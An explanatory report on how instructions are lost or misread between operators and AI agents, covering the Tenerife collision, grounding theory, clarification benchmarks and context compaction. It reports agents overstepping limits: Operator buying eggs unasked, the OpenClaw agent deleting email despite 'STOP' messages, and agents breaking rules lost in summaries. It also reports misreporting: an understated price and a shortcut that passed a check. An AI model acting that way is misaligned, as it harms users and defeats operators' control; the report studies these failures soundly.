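# How information is lost or misread between AI agents and human operators in safety operations

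## How operators and AI agents exchange information, and three ways it fails

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes several steps on its own towards a goal a person has set. People increasingly use agents in safety operations, the ongoing work of watching a system, noticing trouble and acting to prevent or limit harm, as in control rooms, security monitoring, on-call engineering and clinical care. The operator is the person who instructs an agent, supervises it or takes over from it, not the company that deploys it. Operators and agents exchange all information through an interface, which includes chat, displays, alerts, reports and approval prompts.

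Information can fail to get across an interface in three ways. It is lost if it never reaches the receiver or drops out of what the receiver works from. It is unattended if it arrives but the receiver does not notice or consider it. It is misread if the receiver notices it but takes it in a sense the sender did not mean. These failures need different remedies. Sending a message twice helps when the first copy never arrived, but does very little for someone who misunderstood the first copy.

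These three failures also happen without AI. The 1977 Tenerife runway collision involved a version of each, and the cockpit recordings show when each happened.

### The Tenerife collision

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, KLM Flight 4805 and Pan American Flight 1736, collided on the runway of Los Rodeos airport in the Canary Islands. Both had diverted there after a bomb went off at Las Palmas. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident, according to *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study that includes the timed transcript. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so both planes had to taxi along the runway, and low cloud hid them from the tower. The KLM plane reached the far end and turned round while the Pan Am plane was still on the runway in front of it.

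KLM's co-pilot radioed that the flight was ready for take-off and waiting for its air traffic control clearance. The tower answered with a route clearance, which gave a beacon to fly to, a height and a heading. It included the words "right turn after takeoff" but did not give permission to take off. The captain began the take-off while the co-pilot was still repeating the route back, and the co-pilot ended his message with "we're now at take-off". Nobody had asked the controller for take-off clearance, and he understood the phrase to mean that the plane was at its take-off position. His mistake was understandable, since when the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first heard the tape together, "no-one, or hardly anyone" realised that the phrase meant the plane was moving. Aviation Safety Network's entry on the accident quotes a finding that both sides had used their usual terminology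 and that the misinterpretation arose from it.

The controller said "Okay", and about two seconds later, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway. The overlapping transmissions produced a whistle in the KLM cockpit that lasted between three and four seconds. The loss was partial, although people often describe both calls as lost. The investigators wrote that reception was worse than it should have been, but that the tower's message did not become unintelligible. Nobody in the KLM cockpit acted on what got through.

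A few seconds later the tower asked Pan Am to report when the runway was clear, and Pan Am agreed to. The KLM crew could hear this exchange. The flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain replied emphatically, "Oh, yes." Neither the engineer nor the co-pilot pressed the point, which the investigators thought was perhaps because of the captain's great prestige. The planes collided about thirteen seconds later. The correct information had reached the cockpit and the engineer had drawn the right inference from it, but the captain, who could have stopped the plane, did not attend to it.

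Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), identified the captain's actions as the fundamental cause: he took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to "stand by", did not stop when Pan Am reported its position, and gave his flight engineer a wrong answer. The report lists the overlapping calls and "inadequate language" as contributing factors, along with fast-changing visibility and a strict Dutch limit on duty hours that the captain was close to breaching. The visibility and the duty limit may help to explain why he mistook a message for permission to take off.

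To prevent misreading after the accident, the Spanish board recommended using standard, unequivocal wording and keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances. A mailing-list message headed *Runway Incursion .... Tenerife 40th Anniversary* relays retired controller Philippe Domogala's account that controllers now avoid "take-off" except in the take-off clearance itself. He also says engineers devised a system to prevent simultaneous transmissions, which can cause messages to be lost, but no authority ever made it mandatory.

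### How people check that they have understood each other

Psychologists can explain fairly exactly what went wrong in those radio calls. Common ground is what both parties know and know that they share, and Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process of building it grounding. Their central claim is that saying something is not enough to communicate it. The listener also has to give evidence of having understood, and the speaker has to register that evidence. If the evidence shows a problem, they repair it before going on. They stop when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, so a casual chat needs less evidence than a dosage or a runway clearance.

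In one example, from a recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she says "no". Her first reply shows him that she caught most of the question but was unsure of the end. His "yeah" confirms what she heard. Only her "no", which fits the question, shows him that she has understood it.

People look for positive evidence of this kind and do not settle for the absence of complaints. It comes in three common forms: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a next turn that makes sense as a reply, and plain continued attention. An acknowledgement is the weakest of these in one respect, since the listener who says "uh huh" is passing up a chance to ask. The controller's "Okay" at Tenerife had exactly that form. (It made no difference to the outcome. The Spanish report notes that the take-off had begun about six and a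 half seconds earlier.)

Clark and Brennan describe four states a listener can be in: she has not noticed that anyone spoke, she noticed but did not make out the words, she heard the words correctly but did not understand them, or she understood what the speaker meant. If a message is lost or goes unnoticed, the listener does not know that anyone spoke, and the sender cannot tell which happened because neither produces a response. Misreading is harder to catch because the listener judges her own understanding. If she has misread a message, she believes she understood it and has no reason to ask. The four states leave out a further step, in which the listener decides how much weight to give the message. The KLM captain heard his engineer's question but gave it no weight when he answered.

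The theory also separates two things that speakers may need to establish: the exact words and what they refer to. Repeating a message back confirms the words but may leave the reference unclear. The tower told the Pan Am crew to leave the runway at the third exit on the left. When they asked for confirmation, the controller replied, "The third one, sir, one, two, three, third, third one." The crew now knew the exact words but were still unsure which exits he was counting, and one of them wondered aloud about it a couple of minutes later, before they missed the intended turning. Asking whether he meant taxiway C-3 or C-4 would have settled the matter. The Spanish report makes the same criticism, though it does not consider the missed exit very relevant to the collision, since Pan Am twice reported that it was still on the runway.

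### What a screen takes away

Grounding takes effort, and how much depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have. People talking face to face share their surroundings, see each other, hear each other, receive messages as the other produces them, can send and receive at once, and keep their turns in order. A typed exchange between two terminals keeps only the prompt delivery and the order of turns, but it adds a record that the reader can go back over, which speech lacks.

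Typed conversation lacks voices and faces, which provide much of the evidence people use to repair misunderstandings. In speech, a listener can say "okay" right at the word it answers, or look puzzled halfway through a sentence, and the speaker will adjust. In typing, the "okay" comes late and may interrupt, so people send fewer of them. Changing turns also takes more effort, so people pack more into each turn. As the theory predicts, an operator may type a long instruction and go off to do something else, leaving one "understood" at the end to cover every item in it.

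Computers add their own difficulty, which *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) illustrates with a man copying two files into a public folder. After each copy command, the system returns a bare prompt. He reasonably takes this to mean that the file went where he intended, but it means only that the machine is ready for the next command. He later finds that the folder never existed. The system had written the first file under the folder's name, then overwritten it with the second. Experienced users learn to do the system's part of the grounding themselves by listing the folder's contents after every such command.

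Brennan concluded that an interface's success depends on the evidence it gives its users, whether it resembles a set of tools or a conversational partner. Graphical programs did well because they kept the objects in view, let people act in small reversible steps and showed each result at once. Ordinary language alone did not make an interface conversational. Today's chat-based agents accept ordinary language but can still give the operator little more than a prompt and a cheerful reply.

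### What changes when one party is an AI agent

Clark and Brennan wrote about two people, so their theory needs care when applied to a person and an agent. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human-Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, warn that a human team is only a metaphor for a person working with an agent, because people and agents represent the world differently. Their example is a robot told to put a glass of water down. A person would look for a table and ask only if there was no obvious place. Agents built on large language models, which came after the report, handle everyday phrases like this far better, but the operator still has to find out which inference the agent made. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, keep the term "common ground" but restrict it to practical alignment on goals, states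 and likely outcomes, without implying that agents understand things as people do.

One difference in memory is that a language model can use only the text in its context window, which is limited in size. Over months of use, as Bansal and colleagues point out, the shared history can grow without limit, and a single tool may return a thousand documents at once, so something has to select what the model sees. An operator can scroll back to Monday's instruction and will regard it as common ground, even though it may no longer be in the agent's context window.

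Speed also makes repair harder, because repair needs time between a message and the action that follows from it. Bansal and colleagues already described agents that take tens or hundreds of actions, some in fractions of a second or in parallel. If an agent has reached step 90 by the time an operator reads about step 12, any question about step 12 comes too late to matter.

The state of the world may also change while the agent works. Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a review that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. It also notes that some researchers treat shared situation awareness and common ground as one idea, but that common-ground methods are hard to apply and lack measures, whereas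 situation awareness has well-tested ones. Using both makes sense because grounding explains how a misunderstanding arises, while situation awareness can be measured in experiments.

People and AI systems draw on different sensors and sources and interpret them differently, so they can easily understand the same situation differently. An agent that read a pressure value ten minutes ago will keep relying on it unless something prompts a new reading. People who oversee highly automated systems also tend to have low situation awareness, and the National Academies committee adds that making the system more transparent helps only when someone is paying attention to it. Each team member needs the awareness that their own task requires, even if someone else on the team already has it. At Tenerife, the flight engineer had doubts, but the captain was at the controls.

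The last difference is in how doubt shows. People hesitate when they are unsure, and listeners use the "um" and the pause to judge how committed a speaker is to what he says, as Brennan reports from experiments. A language model's prose has no such involuntary signal. It can include explicit statements of doubt, but a wrong answer may read as smoothly as a right one. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart features of a public dataset of leaves. The tool that ran the code could not reach the internet, so they got a chart of simulated data, which can look as neat as a chart of real data.

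Bansal and colleagues sort such problems into twelve challenges. Three concern what users must convey: the goal, the preferences and limits the agent should respect, and what it should do differently next time. Five concern what the agent must convey: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it has achieved the goal. The remaining four apply in both directions: how users can verify the agent's behaviour, how the agent can behave consistently, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to take into account. They drew the list from their experience of building agents and from earlier literature, and they do not call it exhaustive. The list does not measure how often each failure occurs, and its examples are mostly trips, shopping, code and literature searches, which differ greatly from control-room work.

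### The path of a message

Suppose an on-call engineer tells an agent to free up space on a failing server but leave the backups alone. Two folders could match the name "backups", and the agent picks one without asking. An hour later, the agent's history no longer fits in its context window, so software replaces the early part with a summary, and the agent passes some of the work to a second agent. The instruction about backups may be lost at either step. The engineer sees a green tick and assumes the backups are intact, but the tick only means that a job has finished. The agent's report lists what it deleted and omits what it never checked. At the end of the shift, a colleague takes over with the report and a few spoken remarks to go on. She approves a request from the agent, one of dozens that night. By the time she sees what is happening and types "stop", the deletion is already running.

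## Ambiguous instructions and when an agent should ask

The on-call engineer could not correct the agent's choice of backup folder because the agent never mentioned making one. An operator puts only part of an intention into words, and those words may have more than one reading. The agent settles on a reading, often silently, turns it into a plan and carries it out. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They argue that users hand over discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to pursue the goal.

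Things can go wrong at any of these steps, even when the goal is clear. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the substitution only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

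*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to a vague request into three types: the agent asks for clarification, states an assumption and carries on, or shows no sign of having noticed the vagueness. A stated assumption helps only if the operator reads it in time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the agent may already have changed someone's files or accounts.

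### Kinds of ambiguity

An instruction is ambiguous, in the sense that matters here, if its readings call for different actions. "Restart the web server" is clear enough where there is only one. Five kinds come up easily in safety operations:

| What is unclear | Instruction | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object | "Shut down the old server." | The one with the oldest hardware | The one the team replaced last week |
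| How far | "Block that address." | On the firewall that reported it | On every firewall in the company |
| How long | "Silence this alarm, they're testing." | Until the test ends | Until someone switches it back on |
| Question or order | "Can you isolate that laptop?" | Tell me whether it is possible | Do it now |
| Who may authorise | "Delete the account once it's approved." | The employee's manager approves | The security lead approves |

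Researchers have tested some kinds of ambiguity much more than others. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how clearly an instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. It left ambiguity about time to later work, although temporary exceptions are routine in monitoring.

In the best-known case of an agent treating a question as an order, OpenAI's Operator bought eggs that a newspaper columnist had only asked it to find. *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes his February 2025 test of Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, gave it his address and logged it in to grocery services that held his card details. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and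 he told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to another site and, while he was away from the computer, bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

Most people would take "find" as a request for information, but a customer who wants to buy something also provides an address, a login and permission to fill a basket. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, however it read the request. OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and that it was working on stricter confirmations and better detection of ambiguous situations. Confirmation is the safer of the two to rely on, because it depends on the type of action and not on whether the agent notices that an instruction is ambiguous.

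### A worked example and a rule for asking

In this invented example, Dana works nights in a security operations centre, where analysts watch a company's network for signs of attack. One detection rule raises an alert whenever an account logs in from two countries within an hour. These alerts page her a dozen times a night, nearly always because an employee has switched on a service that makes a connection appear to come from abroad. At two in the morning, she tells the monitoring agent, "Stop paging me for false alarms."

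The analyst on shift wants her phone to stay quiet while the alerts keep going into the log, but her instruction could also mean deleting the rules that raise the alerts. She doesn't say whether she means tonight or for good, whether her colleagues should still get pages, or whether an analyst on shift may change detection rules at all. The agent has permission to edit rules but not to change phone settings, so it chooses deletion. It plans to delete the rules with the most false alarms and check that the pages stop. It then deletes three rules and reports that the false-alarm pages have stopped.

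Dana's phone is quiet, as she asked, but it would have been quiet under either reading of her request. Nine days later, someone abroad logs in with a stolen password, and the alert log has no record of it.

A simple rule would have prevented this. If *p* is the chance of a wrong reading, *L* the loss from acting on it and *c* the burden of asking, an agent should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that deletion is the wrong reading. Restoring the rules and searching nine days of login records would take the team 500 minutes, and answering the question would take Dana 2 minutes. Going ahead then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 500 = 100 minutes, fifty times as long as the question would take. The two are equal when *p* is 2/500, or 0.4%, so the agent would have to be more than 99.6% sure of its reading before it made sense to go ahead without asking.

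With stakes like these, the agent doesn't need a good estimate of the probability, because it should ask for clarification at either a 5% or a 40% chance of error. But it has to notice that a second reading exists. An agent that sees only one reading in effect sets *p* to zero and will never ask, however large the loss.

The simple form assumes that the answer removes all of the risk. If it would remove only half, the threshold doubles to 0.8%. The simple form also assumes that Dana answers at once. If she takes 30 minutes to reply while an infection spreads, and each minute of delay adds 10 minutes of repair work, asking adds 302 minutes of work. The threshold then rises to about 60%, so an agent with a 20% chance of being wrong should act without asking. Frequent questions also lead people to approve prompts without reading them.

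An agent can also reduce the loss by choosing an action that is easy to undo. Disabling the three rules instead of deleting them would make them quick to restore, but they would still miss the stolen password while disabled.

### Whether coding agents notice, ask and benefit

The rule is only useful if agents notice ambiguity and ask good questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these two abilities separately and also measured how much agents gain from the answers. They used 500 real problem reports from Python software projects that human annotators had judged complete enough to solve. A language model rewrote each report as a short summary, leaving out details such as code and error messages.

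Agents then tried to fix the software in three settings. In the first, they had the full report. In the second, they had only the summary and could not ask questions. In the third, they had the summary and could question a second language model that played the user. This model had the full report and the locations of the files that needed changing, and it said so when it did not have an answer. A fix counted as working if it passed the project's own tests.

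To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers randomly gave them either a full report or a summary and let them choose whether to ask a question. Random guessing would be right half the time. When told only that they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask a question for 44% of the summaries and Claude Sonnet 3.5 for 81%. When told that asking was critical to success, Sonnet 4 failed to ask for 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly for only 3% of the full reports, for an overall accuracy of 89%.

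The same encouragement did not work for every model. Sonnet 3.5 did best with a milder prompt, at 84%. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the already complete reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

The questions also differed in quality. Sonnet 4 got about as much new information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six when asking was compulsory, because it searched the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. Deepseek-v2 asked about implementation details that a real user might not know. Llama asked few questions, and they were too general to help much. Getting an answer also did not guarantee a solution. Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku 26.8%.

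Every model solved more tasks when it received answers to its questions than when it worked from the summary alone, with gains of up to 74%. Every model still performed significantly worse than it did with the full report. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance, and Llama reached 54%.

The prompt in that part of the study required agents to ask questions, so these gains show how much the answers helped but not how often agents would choose to ask. The simulated user was also always available and may have been more cooperative than a real one. The summaries had less detail than the vague reports people actually write, which probably made the gaps easier to notice.

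### Newer models in 2026

Newer models are better at programming, but in tests from 2026 they were still poor at deciding when to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people plant three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks. The gaps were missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions. The agents could ask a simulated human, who gave useful answers only to questions about a planted gap.

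Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. An agent that resolves three gaps out of four still fails the task, so the share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure of how well an agent asks. That share was also low, at 61% for Opus 4.6 on the database tasks and at most 36% for any model on the software tasks.

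Most of the gaps became visible only after work had begun. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that the broader benchmarks of long tasks do not vary the timing of questions, so researchers know less about the best moment to ask.

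Ji and colleagues tested agents on 69 tasks that are closer to safety operations, including restarting a deployment, deleting stale branches of code and silencing a known alert. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction and kept everything else the same. The agents ran without human approval. They touched the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the model and the software around it.

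Instructions that were vague about their target did the most harm. When the instruction named the target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", they did so in only 8.6%. In the group of tasks that included silencing an alert, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 77.2% of runs, though Ji and colleagues treat that number as a trend rather than a precise estimate.

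The possible damage, *L* in the rule, made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% of runs where it would affect a shared or live system. The study compared only two levels of damage, so this was a weaker test than the one for targets, but the result held for all five combinations of model and software.

How often an agent asked also depended on its harness, the software that runs a model's actions and supplies its tools. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's harness and in 10.5% under another. Ji and colleagues suspect the difference comes from having an explicit tool for asking the user. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs.

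*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are especially unlikely to ask about missing constraints. It tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 models on 48 tasks, removing the goal, context or constraints or making them vague. With full instructions, agents finished 77.0% of runs, nearly all of them within the rules. Without a stated goal, they finished only 13.8%. Without stated constraints, they finished 77.5%, but every finished run broke at least one of the omitted rules.

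That test is harsh, because an agent can obey an unstated rule only by asking or by luck, but it is realistic, because operators forget to mention things. An agent with no goal soon gets stuck, whereas an agent that doesn't know about a prohibition can finish the task without noticing anything wrong. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents asked would raise success by 24.1 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 where the constraints were missing. Nobody answered the questions in the experiment, so the estimate assumes that an agent given an answer would do as well as it did with full instructions.

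### What developers' documents ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, comes fairly close to stating the rule in words. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the equivalent advice in an earlier version as a guideline, a default that context can override. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects.

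Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. This is sensible, because a strict rule about asking would produce many pointless questions. But an operator cannot tell from a phrase like "as appropriate" whether an agent will ask before it deletes a detection rule. She has to test the agent or have the harness require confirmation for that action.

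### Questions, restatements and plans

Clarifying questions have the best evidence of any remedy, as the coding studies show, but they depend on the agent noticing that information is missing. Prompts help some models. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that, in question-answering tasks, other models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information.

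Training seems more promising. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to ask better questions, and it also solved more tasks, including tasks of a type it had not trained on. The model trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Models using other methods asked about as often but were much less accurate about when to ask, so asking often is not a sign of good judgement.

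Operators can remove some of the ambiguity by naming the exact target, as Ji and colleagues recommend, and by stating what is off limits before anything else, as Huang and colleagues recommend. But Passi and Singh observe that an operator who spells out every detail has done much of the work she meant to delegate.

In a read-back, the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can correct it. This checks only the words, as the Tenerife taxi instructions showed, and typed words usually arrive intact. If the agent had answered Dana with "Understood, I'll stop paging you for false alarms", she would have agreed. Armies also use back-briefing, in which the receiver restates the intent and the intended action in their own words. If the agent had answered "I'll delete rules 14, 22 and 31 for everyone, permanently", she would have objected at once. A useful restatement names the objects, extent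 and duration, which the original instruction left open.

Reviewing a plan lets the operator correct the method as well as the goal, but it takes more of her time, and agents often change their plans as they work. The agent in the fly study had a sound procedure and still skipped a step. A plan review would suit Dana's case well, since the plan would contain the word "delete". For a task with hundreds of steps, it makes more sense to approve the goal and the limits in advance and have the harness stop the agent at any destructive step.

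### Restricted languages

Some people would stop giving agents orders in ordinary language. Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, argues that natural language is inherently ambiguous and dependent on context because it evolved among speakers who shared a great deal of context and whose interests only partly agreed. Programming languages remove both problems, and armies already reduce them with standard vocabularies, fixed formats for orders and read-back. An agent has to turn a loose request into exact commands, and can lose the intent in the process. Freestone expects the models to improve but the language to keep these problems, so he would limit agents to low-stakes work, with back-briefing or clarifying questions as a minimum safeguard.

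Controlled English, which has a limited vocabulary and grammar, is one way to restrict the language of instructions without writing code. In the version that aircraft manufacturers use for maintenance manuals, each approved word generally has one meaning. "Follow", for example, means "come after", so the manuals use "obey" for carrying out an instruction. A similar vocabulary for Dana's team could reserve "mute" for stopping notifications and "remove" for deleting a rule.

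This would settle whether she meant muting or deleting, but not which rule she meant, because "Remove the old rule" is valid Controlled English and may still fit three rules. A fully formal language does not guarantee understanding either. The man in Brennan's example who lost a file typed exact copy commands, and the system carried them out correctly.

Freestone also blames language too much. In Ji and colleagues' study, every agent received the same instructions, but the share of runs in which an agent asked a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. Much of the difference therefore came from the model and its harness, and developers can change both.

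The main objection to restricted languages is that they fail when something new happens. Freestone himself notes that animal signals form a closed set, whereas a person can say something entirely new in ordinary language and still be understood. He also accepts that rigid prompts sacrifice flexibility. If Dana has commands to isolate a machine and to restore it, she can't use them to say, "Cut that machine off, but keep the door cameras running until the guard is out." She is most likely to need a sentence like that in an emergency, when a misreading would also do the most harm.

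A mixed approach is more practical. A team can give fixed meanings to the few verbs for actions that can do lasting damage, such as "delete" and "disable", and require an exact target and duration with each. Operators can then describe everything else in ordinary language, and the agent restates any unusual request in the fixed terms before it acts. The evidence comes more from aviation and military practice than from trials with AI agents, but this approach would have caught Dana's problem with one short message.

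## Instructions and warnings lost in summaries and handovers between agents

Even if Dana had corrected her agent's plan at two in the morning, the agent would still have needed her correction at four, several hundred alerts later. A summary of its history, or a handover to another agent, can omit an instruction the agent had understood and was obeying.

### How compaction works

Everything an agent reads and writes takes up space in its context window, including the operator's messages, the files it opens and the output of its commands. Software measures this space in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the window is nearly full, the harness makes room by compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

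1. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens with a limit, typically 90–95% of the window.
2. When the history reaches the limit, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far.
3. The harness discards the old history and starts a fresh context containing the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent carries on from the summary until the window fills up again.

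OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps the most recent messages word for word and summarises only the older ones. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives a second reason for compacting: a model's responses get worse as a conversation grows.

The prompt for a summary often asks for the operator's rules. The one in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, as copied in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), asks for a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task" and lists constraints and user preferences among the things to include. But it also asks the model to be concise. In the tests in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average, to a few hundred tokens. That space also has to hold everything the agent needs for its next step, so a one-line rule from the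 start of the night could be left out.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched the AI agent OpenClaw delete her email while she messaged it to stop. She ran the agent on a Mac mini and instructed it from her phone. For weeks she had used it on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to delete and waited for her decision.

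She then tried it on her real inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which "it lost my original instruction".

Her screenshots show what happened next. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent to describe what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on running commands. One of them, which it had labelled "Nuclear option", would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. She could not stop it from the phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes there. (Commenters told her that OpenClaw does recognise a plain "stop", Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the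 inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports. None of her messages was only that word.)

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts it at hundreds of messages, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. Within about two weeks, a speaker at a Barcelona trade fair told the audience that the agent had deleted the director's entire inbox, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

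Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but she had spent weeks testing, which is more care than many people take. The toy inbox was probably too small to fill the context window, so her tests never exercised the part that failed.

The explanation is also her own, and the summary that would confirm it is not public. Before the incident, she had deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to "be proactive", but she thought she might have missed one.

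Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction alone could produce this behaviour. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 messages. They asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to act until the user said so. After compaction, a scripted user sent a phrase such as "Keep going". None of the phrases authorised a deletion. They made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, for 100 sessions.

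Thirty sessions had deletions, all of them after compaction. In 28 of these, the rule was missing from the summary. One summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten messages. The user meant "continue suggesting", but nothing left in the agent's context supported that reading.

Yue's explanation is therefore plausible, though the experiment cannot show what happened on her machine. In 47 of the 75 sessions where the summaries dropped the rule, the agent still deleted nothing.

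### How often instructions survive

Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", into long conversations and agent histories. On average, 17% of the rules survived compaction, but the rate varied widely. The commercial model GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst.

Rules stated early were the most likely to be lost in summaries. With one of the better summarisers, 36% of rules survived when they appeared at the start of an agent's history, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. This is a problem because people tend to state their ground rules first. Opening a rule with "This is an important constraint" helped a little, raising survival from 24% to 38% at best. Repeating a rule also helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions.

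The 17% may not carry over to a real control room. The models were mostly small, and Wang and colleagues built many of the histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, then inserted the same 15 rules regardless of topic. In 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of the users' instructions survived the next compaction.

That average understates the loss of some kinds of instruction. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The on-call engineer's order to free up space on the server is of the first kind, and "leave the backups alone" is of the last. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue. An agent can also recover much of what it was building by reading its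 own files, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

They found the same weakness in long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules, although the prompt had asked for constraints to be included. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, barely changed the task scores of the models with the largest context windows, so a team that judges compaction by whether the work gets finished could easily miss the dropped rules.

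The cheating in those programming tasks began before the first compaction, so it is weak evidence that losing a rule changes what an agent does. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence of harm. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. They never carried out the request when the full history was in view, but did so in 30% of cases after compaction. For five of the models, an AI judge checked whether the summaries still contained the rule, including some summaries from tests with hostile text. The violation rate was 0% when the rule had survived and 38% when it had not.

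Chen also edited a summary that had lost a rule. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when it was missing and in none when Chen put it back. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. These summaries were deliberately short, and longer ones would give lower rates. The share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23% as the limit fell from 300 words to 15.

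Compaction increased violations of local rules the most. Violations of company policies, such as spending limits, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's personal data, rose by only 6. Models tend to respect these general norms without a reminder. Safety operations depend heavily on local rules that a model can't learn from its training, such as keeping a certain valve shut until Thursday.

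### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to store rules where compaction cannot affect them. Chen's version, called pinning, copies the rules word for word into a separate store and puts them back after every compaction. Pinning added about 47 tokens and cut violations to 0%, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list. The list caught over 90% of the rules. A summary prompt that specifically asked for the rules caught at most 38% on the hardest histories.

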